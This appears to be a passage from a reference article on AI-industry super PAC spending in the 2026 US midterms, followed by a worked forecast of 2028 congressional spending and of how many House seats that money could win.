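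The industry's clearest federal gains came from the White House. Trump rescinded Biden's AI safety order on his first day in office and published an industry-friendly action plan in July 2025, both before Leading the Future launched. Technology companies and executives had donated generously to his inauguration, but he had already promised during the campaign to repeal the order, so even those gifts may have changed little.

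The president can also refuse what the companies ask for. In September 2026, after the leaders of the major AI companies called for a slowdown and urgent federal legislation, Trump denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026).

Leading the Future's choice of candidates suggests that it may have cared more about building relationships with lawmakers than about changing their views. It spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which is hard to explain as a way of discouraging regulation. Matt Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the aim may be to win over a few members who can stop bills. That would help the industry against federal safety rules, but state laws stay in force unless Congress preempts them, which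 requires a majority.

After the election, Hashim predicted that members would fear industry PACs less and that a stronger bill, with narrower preemption, would pass in early 2027. Irwin, Hashim and Ford were more cautious in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026), noting that the new Democratic majority agrees on little about AI. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

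### State laws

State bills are a better place to look for deterrence, because one sponsor can matter a great deal and a legislature may pay little attention to national opinion. But the best-known cases don't show a simple effect of super PAC money.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Wiener's first major AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 after heavy industry lobbying, when no large AI super PAC existed. A year later, with Leading the Future and Meta's California group both newly launched, he signed Wiener's milder SB 53. New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In both states the governor softened the legislation, and the industry got a weaker law than the one it first opposed. Lobbying explains this outcome at least as well as the threat of campaign ads does.

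Successful deterrence would be hard to detect, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill never casts a vote on it. Researchers could look for it by listing the legislators who sponsored AI safety bills before the attacks on Bores began, then checking whether those in states where the networks were active later sponsored fewer such bills than those in other states. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

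California, at least, shows no sign of backing away from AI regulation. In November 2026 a report that Newsom commissioned recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns of AI systems and to cap the use of AI in building more powerful AI. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to put the recommendations into law.

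## A worked forecast for 2028

AI groups will probably spend more on congressional races in the 2028 cycle than the roughly $80 million they spent in 2026. The most likely total is about $115 million, with $50 million from light-regulation groups and $65 million from stronger-safeguards groups, and there is about a three-in-four chance that it falls between $50 million and $250 million. If either camp put its money into toss-up House races and the other didn't respond, it could expect to win two or three extra seats. Opposing spending would probably cut that to about one. The 2028 figures and probabilities are this reference's estimates, because nobody appears to have published a forecast in dollars.

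### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

Most predictions about AI money in 2026 were too high because they treated announced money as money that groups would soon spend.

| Date | Forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launched with $100M and hoped to match Fairshake's 2024 success | It disclosed $75.8M and spent $36.0M on federal candidates |
| Autumn 2025 | Astral Codex Ten put the network's seed funding at $200M | As above |
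| Late 2025 | Public First set a first fundraising target of $50M | It claimed $80M by mid-2026 and spent $26.8M on federal candidates |
| July 2026 | Axios wrote that the biggest spending might lie ahead | The two main networks spent about $19M after June, compared with at least $44M before |
| October 2026 | Hashim and Irwin bet against any big moves by Leading the Future before the election | It spent another $7.6M and kept more than $20M |

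Leading the Future's announced total rose from $100 million at launch to more than $125 million in February 2026 and more than $140 million in April. Its federal filings always showed much less. When Axios reported the February figure, the super PAC had disclosed $50.1 million for the previous year. By July, the AI groups said they had raised a combined total of more than $200 million, according to CNBC.

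Leading the Future spent 26 percent of its claimed total on federal candidates, and Public First spent 34 percent. If a network announces $200 million for 2028, a reasonable first guess is that it will spend $50 million to $70 million of that on ads about federal candidates.

Broad counts of gifts need a similar discount. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. Leading the Future's $75.8 million, Anthropic's $40 million and the $65 million that Meta committed to state groups add up to $180.8 million. If those are the main items, more than half of the total was money that Anthropic's terms kept out of elections or that Meta had mostly not spent.

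Forecasts of tactics were more accurate. Astral Codex Ten named Alex Bores as a likely target on the day he entered the race, and predicted ads that did not mention AI. The July forecast of a late surge also came true for crypto. White's September snapshot in *Tech Influence Watch* showed $131.3 million in direct spending by crypto and AI committees together, and the final total was about $250 million. Most of the late money must have come from crypto, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. Committees with large reserves can therefore buy ads very quickly if they see a race worth contesting.

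### Applying other industries' growth rates

The simplest method multiplies AI's 2026 spending by the ratio of one cycle's spending to the previous cycle's in other industries. These ratios ran from 0.57, for Fairshake's fundraising after its first big cycle, to 2.51, for corporate gifts to super PACs between 2022 and 2024. The most relevant is probably 1.33, finance's increase from a midterm to a presidential cycle, excluding money for the presidential race.

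| Growth ratio | Light-regulation | Stronger-safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | $21M | $25M | $46M |
| 1.33 | $48M | $59M | $107M |
| 2.51 | $91M | $111M | $202M |

The forecast's weak point is its starting figure, because about a third of it came from a single primary. Without the $8.1 million spent against Bores and the $19.4 million that Transformer counted in his support, the 2026 total falls to $53 million, and a ratio of 1.33 gives about $70 million for 2028. The stronger-safeguards groups also lose their lead, since they spent about $25 million in other races and the light-regulation groups spent about $28 million.

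The forecast should still give the Bores race some weight, because both networks wanted a test case and 2028 will offer others, especially if legislators who wrote state AI laws run for Congress. The $70 million is a reasonable estimate for a cycle without such a contest.

### What the donors may do

Leading the Future's budget depends mainly on Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose combined giving to crypto and AI super PACs has been steady, at about $70 million in the 2024 cycle and $74 million in 2026. Axios reported that all of the $25 million Leading the Future's lead committee raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from the two men and their firm. Their wealth would allow them to give more. Astral Codex Ten put Andreessen's fortune at $2 billion in 2025, so a $25 million gift is a little over 1 percent of it.

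Greg Brockman is much less likely to give again. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would give $50 million in two equal parts, and told The New York Times in February that the second would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. It had not arrived by the end of June. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blog post in June saying that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the distraction. The article also reports that some OpenAI staff pledged over $200,000 in total the following month to Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the network he had funded.

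The words "at this time" leave Brockman room to give again. But his staff objected to the gift because they saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and they would probably object to another. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that the Brockmans give $25 million or more to a light-regulation group for 2028.

Jay Carney, who works for Ron Conway, told Politico that Conway regretted ever giving to the network, according to Hashim and Irwin. His regret matters less for the budget, because he and the other smaller donors had supplied only about 1 percent of the network's disclosed money. It hurts the network politically, because Conway is a prominent Democratic donor and the network had presented itself as bipartisan. Hashim and Irwin expect the remaining donors to regroup around a "likely much more partisan" plan for 2028. A more partisan network might raise more, since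 finance gives most of its super PAC money to groups that help one party win, but it would have less influence over the other party's lawmakers.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. His remark is weak evidence about Leading the Future, because he is not among its known large donors, but it makes a direct gift from OpenAI less likely.

The network told Politico that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who actually cares, according to Gage. A group that had just lost its most visible races would say this whatever it planned. The better evidence that it will stay is that it finished the cycle with more than $20 million unspent, which a network preparing to close would have had little reason to do.

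Sledge reports another explanation for the unspent money. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen argued that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centers and stepped back from close races when they found out. If Claypool is right, the reserve could stay unspent in 2028 too.

Crypto donors faced a worse embarrassment when FTX collapsed in November 2022, but the industry returned in the next cycle with a far larger campaign, funded partly by Andreessen and Horowitz. That is one reason to expect the retreat of late 2026 to be temporary.

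Adding up the light-regulation donors gives this range:

| Source of money | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in Leading the Future's accounts | $20M | $20M | $20M |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $20M | $50M | $75M |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $0 | $0 | $25M |
| Other donors and companies | $0 | $5M | $60M |
| Total available | $40M | $75M | $180M |
| Share that pays for candidate ads | 50% | 65% | 65% |
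| **Candidate spending** | **$20M** | **$49M** | **$117M** |

The 65 percent comes from 2026, when about two-thirds of the money Leading the Future disclosed paying out went to ads about federal candidates. The low case assumes the network again holds back part of its reserve. The high case assumes a large company joins. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) noted that Google and Meta were already backing a super PAC together. Either could easily afford to add $60 million.

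The stronger-safeguards side's money is harder to total because its largest known donor, Anthropic, doesn't allow its gifts to be spent on elections, and the Public First nonprofit doesn't publish its balance. But that side could potentially raise more. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.3 trillion. If employees hold about 8 percent of the company, an assumed stake worth $100 billion, they could give super PACs $100 million by donating 0.1 percent of it. Employees usually have to wait about six months after a listing to sell shares, so they could sell by mid-2027, well before the 2028 primaries.

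Few employees may want to give, and a stock market listing can discourage political activity because shareholders may not want a public fight with the White House. A middle estimate therefore starts from 2026 spending, when Public First's PACs spent $26.8 million and the other stronger-safeguards groups spent about $17.6 million. Raising those to $35 million and $20 million, and adding $15 million from newly wealthy staff, gives $70 million. The low case is about $25 million and assumes that a new federal law satisfies many donors. The high case is about $180 million and assumes $80 million of staff money and growth in both kinds of group.

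Super PAC totals would also miss some of this money. Astral Codex Ten calculated that 1,000 supporters of AI safety giving $7,000 each would supply $7 million directly to candidates. Because candidates pay the lowest rate for television time, that money could buy as many ads as $14 million from a super PAC that pays double. Enough of these donors could matter in a few dozen races, though none could individually match a $25 million donor.

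### What Congress may do first

The third way to estimate spending starts from what donors have at stake, but the stakes set no useful ceiling. If a strict law would cut a $1.3 trillion company's value by 1 percent, or $13 billion, then a campaign that made the law one percentage point less likely would be worth $130 million to that company alone. By this reasoning, every large AI company could justify spending more than the whole industry did in 2026, yet most spent almost nothing.

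Policy stakes are a better guide to when companies spend. In 2009, during the Affordable Care Act debate, drug companies' lobbying was 36 percent above their average. AI donors' budgets for 2028 will therefore depend on whether Congress has already settled the questions they care about.

Hashim expects a strong law in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks lawmakers may also consider strict liability for developers. Even with 56 senators, the most that seemed possible the morning after the election, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump would also have to sign the bill. Hashim thinks the election makes that more likely too, partly because AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president after 2028.

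The table shows three outcomes. The multipliers on each camp's 2026 spending are judgements, with the drug industry's 36 percent as a rough guide to how much a legislative fight adds.

| What Congress does before the 2028 campaign | Probability | Light-regulation | Stronger-safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a law that both camps can accept | 35% | 0.75 × → $27M | 0.8 × → $36M |
| Passes no major AI law | 40% | 1.4 × → $51M | 1.6 × → $71M |
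| Passes a strict law that industry wants to weaken | 25% | 2.0 × → $72M | 1.2 × → $53M |
| **Weighted average** | | **$48M** | **$54M** |

A strict law would raise the industry's spending more than its opponents', because companies would be trying to change rules that already cost them money, while some safety donors would think they had won. Crypto provides some support for this, since regulators were already threatening its core business when Fairshake campaigned in 2024.

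A compromise law would lower spending on both sides but not end it. Fairshake spent more in 2026 than in 2024, even though Congress had passed the stablecoin law it wanted, because its larger bill was still pending.

### Low, middle and high figures

| Method | Light-regulation: low, middle, high | Stronger-safeguards: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Growth ratios | $21M, $48M, $91M | $25M, $59M, $111M |
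| Donors | $20M, $49M, $117M | $25M, $70M, $180M |
| Stakes in federal law | $27M, $48M, $72M | $36M, $54M, $71M |
| **Forecast** | **$20M, $50M, $110M** | **$25M, $65M, $170M** |
| **Probability** | **30%, 50%, 20%** | **20%, 50%, 30%** |

Each forecast figure represents a range of outcomes around it. The middle figures agree closely, but two of the three methods start from the same 2026 totals, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The donor count is more independent and produces the widest range.

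The light-regulation groups get a higher chance of a low outcome because one of their three main donations is unlikely to recur and they raised no new money in the third quarter of 2026. The stronger-safeguards groups get a higher chance of a high outcome because Anthropic's listing creates many potential donors who have already shown an interest. The probability-weighted average is $53 million for the light-regulation groups and about $89 million for the stronger-safeguards groups. These averages are higher than the middle figures because spending has much further to rise than to fall.

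The two budgets will probably move together. Public First entered the Bores race in response to Leading the Future, and some individual donors began giving after seeing the industry's fundraising. If Leading the Future spends $110 million, its opponents are unlikely to spend only $25 million.

Rapid progress in AI could push the total well above $280 million, the sum of the two high figures. According to Hashim and Irwin, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI systems able to improve themselves without human help will probably become possible in 2027. The growth ratios come from industries whose products changed much more slowly. A serious accident, large job losses or a bill to halt training could also make the record of crypto or finance a poor guide.

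Federal filings will provide an early test of the forecast. Super PACs report only twice in a non-election year, and the reports covering the first half of 2027 are due at the end of July. Leading the Future did not yet exist at the same point in 2025, but its super PAC raised $50.1 million by the end of that year. If Andreessen and Horowitz have given nothing new by the end of 2027, the low case becomes the most likely for the light-regulation side.

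### Prediction markets and the presidential race

No prediction market appears to cover AI groups' 2028 spending. The nearest is a Manifold market on whether AI will be at least as big a political issue as abortion in 2028, and traders put the chance at 82 percent in March 2026. Manifold uses play money, and the market's creator will decide the answer based on campaign talk, interest group money and general political conversation. One trader objected that abortion has single-issue voters and AI does not.

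The objection has grown stronger since then, because in October 2026 fewer than one voter in 200 named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their choice. But AI could attract as much money and discussion as abortion without deciding as many votes, and money is part of what the market measures. The 82 percent therefore modestly supports the middle and high cases.

The presidential election will change how much AI donors spend and what their money buys. Trump can't run again, so both parties will choose new nominees, and AI donors may want to influence those choices. The forecast excludes this money because it covers only AI-focused groups' spending on congressional races. The excluded amount could be large. AI donors had given $42 million to Trump's committees by the middle of 2026, in a cycle without a presidential contest, and crypto companies gave $56.2 million to the main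 super PAC supporting him. Some AI donors might also move money from congressional races to a presidential candidate, which would lower the congressional total.

Each dollar will probably buy less in a House race in 2028. Presidential campaigns compete for the same television time in the autumn, which raises the price super PACs pay. Turnout is also higher in presidential years. If 350,000 people vote in a district instead of 300,000, the same number of persuaded voters moves the margin by one-seventh less.

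### From dollars to seats

The standard estimate is that $1 million, spent at the airtime rates candidates pay, moves the margin in a House general election by about one point. The same amount from a super PAC moves it by 0.5 to 0.7 points, or by 0.4 to 0.6 in a presidential year because turnout is higher. This forecast uses 0.5 points per $1 million.

For a party primary without an incumbent, the forecast uses 1.5 points of margin per $1 million. Carrick Flynn's result in Oregon implied a ceiling of about 1.5 points of vote share per $1 million. The forecast assumes half of that, 0.75 points, which equals 1.5 points of margin between two main candidates. This is a guess from one race, so the primary figures are much less reliable than the others.

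The gain in a candidate's chance of winning is

*Φ((m + g) / s) − Φ(m / s)*

where *g* is the margin the money adds, and *m* and *s* are, as before, the expected lead and the standard deviation of the result. Adding up the gains across races gives the expected number of extra seats. The table spreads each sum evenly in one of three ways, assuming that nobody replies:

- across 36 toss-up House races, the number that the Cook Political Report listed in 2022, with *m* = 0 and *s* = 5;
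- across 25 open primaries between two equally strong candidates, with *m* = 0 and *s* = 10;
- across 50 safe seats where the candidate already leads by 15 points, with *s* = 5.

| Spending | Margin gained in each toss-up | Chance of winning each toss-up | Extra seats: toss-ups | Extra seats: open primaries | Extra seats: safe seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-regulation, $20M | 0.3 points | 52% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
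| Light-regulation, $50M | 0.7 | 56% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| Light-regulation, $110M | 1.5 | 62% | 4.3 | 6.1 | 0.04 |
| Stronger-safeguards, $25M | 0.3 | 53% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Stronger-safeguards, $65M | 0.9 | 57% | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| Stronger-safeguards, $170M | 2.4 | 68% | 6.5 | 8.7 | 0.05 |

In toss-ups, one extra seat costs about $25 million. In safe seats the same money buys almost no seats and can only help build relationships with members who would have won anyway. The largest primary figures are probably too high, because they assume that the seventh million dollars in a race works as well as the first. Flynn, for example, lost his primary even though his backers spent $12.3 million.

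Open primaries look like the best investment, but a seat won there may be worth less. The winner and loser of a primary usually hold similar views, as Bores and Micah Lasher did on AI regulation, so changing who wins might not change any votes in Congress. A toss-up general election decides which party holds the seat, which affects many issues besides AI. An AI group gains from spending there only if the candidates differ on AI or the winner feels grateful.

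The groups have mixed these strategies. Suppose Leading the Future's side followed its 2026 pattern with $50 million, putting $30 million into uncertain primaries, $5 million into toss-ups and $15 million into safe seats. It would expect to gain about 2.0 seats before its opponents responded, almost all from the primaries.

Measured by share of a chamber's votes, money goes about twice as far in a tied Senate race as in House toss-ups. At $200 a vote, doubled because super PACs pay more for airtime, $10 million buys 25,000 votes, or 2.5 points of margin in a state where two million people vote. In a tied race, that raises the chance of winning from 50 to 69 percent, which is worth about 0.2 of a seat. The same $10 million is worth 0.4 of a seat in House toss-ups, but a senator has one vote in 100 rather than one in 435. The Ohio race is a reason not to scale this estimate up, since crypto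 groups spent six times as much there and lost.

### When the other side replies

The two AI camps' spending will partly cancel out. If the camps spent their middle figures backing opposite sides in the same 36 toss-ups, only the $15 million difference would affect the results. The stronger-safeguards groups would gain about 0.6 of a seat at the expense of the light-regulation groups, after the two camps had spent a combined $115 million.

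Complete overlap is unlikely because both networks support candidates of both parties and choose their own races. In 2026, the Bores primary alone accounted for about a third of what the two main networks spent. If a third of the light-regulation groups' $50 million meets an equal amount of rival AI money in 2028, that part buys nothing for either camp:

| | Light-regulation, $50M | Stronger-safeguards, $65M |
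|---|---|---|
| Extra seats in toss-ups with no reply | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| After rival AI money cancels $17M from each side | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| After parties and other groups offset half of the rest | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The last row accounts for the other outside groups in a close race. Super PACs almost never spend alone in general elections, and a candidate's own allies may move their money elsewhere once an AI group arrives. Cox's simulations suggest that this effect is substantial, but nobody has measured its size for a single industry, so the one-half is an assumption.

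One seat rarely changes what Congress does. According to Hashim, Democrats could have held as many as 261 House seats after the 2026 election, 43 more than a majority. One or two seats would decide control of the House in 2028 only if the result were extremely close. A seat could matter more if its holder sat on the committee that writes AI law.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table starts from the light-regulation groups' middle case, $50 million in toss-ups with no replies, which gives 2.0 extra seats. It then changes one assumption at a time.

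| Assumption | Change | Extra seats |
|---|---|---|
| Which races the group picks | Ten-point gaps instead of tied races | 0.3 |
| How much others reply | Replies cancel half the money | 1.0 |
| How much all of it cancels | Replies cancel everything | 0 |
| Margin bought by $1M | 0.25 points | 1.0 |
| Margin bought by $1M | 1.0 points | 3.9 |
| Total spending | $20M | 0.8 |
| Total spending | $110M | 4.3 |
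| When the group picks its races | In spring, when results are less certain (*s* = 8) | 1.2 |

The choice of races matters more than the budget. A group that spent $110 million on races with ten-point gaps would expect to gain, at most, about as many seats as one that spent $20 million on tied races. Choosing well is hard. The forecasters who rated House races in 2026 missed more than a dozen Democratic wins. Booking airtime in the spring to get lower prices makes choosing even harder.

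The effect of $1 million on a race's margin is another large source of doubt, and 2028 spending won't settle it unless the groups change how they work. If Leading the Future chose 36 toss-ups and spent $2.8 million on each of 18 picked at random, the expected gain would be about 1.4 points of margin, and the chance error in the comparison would be about 1.7 points. Even a $50 million experiment would therefore be too small to show clearly whether the money worked.
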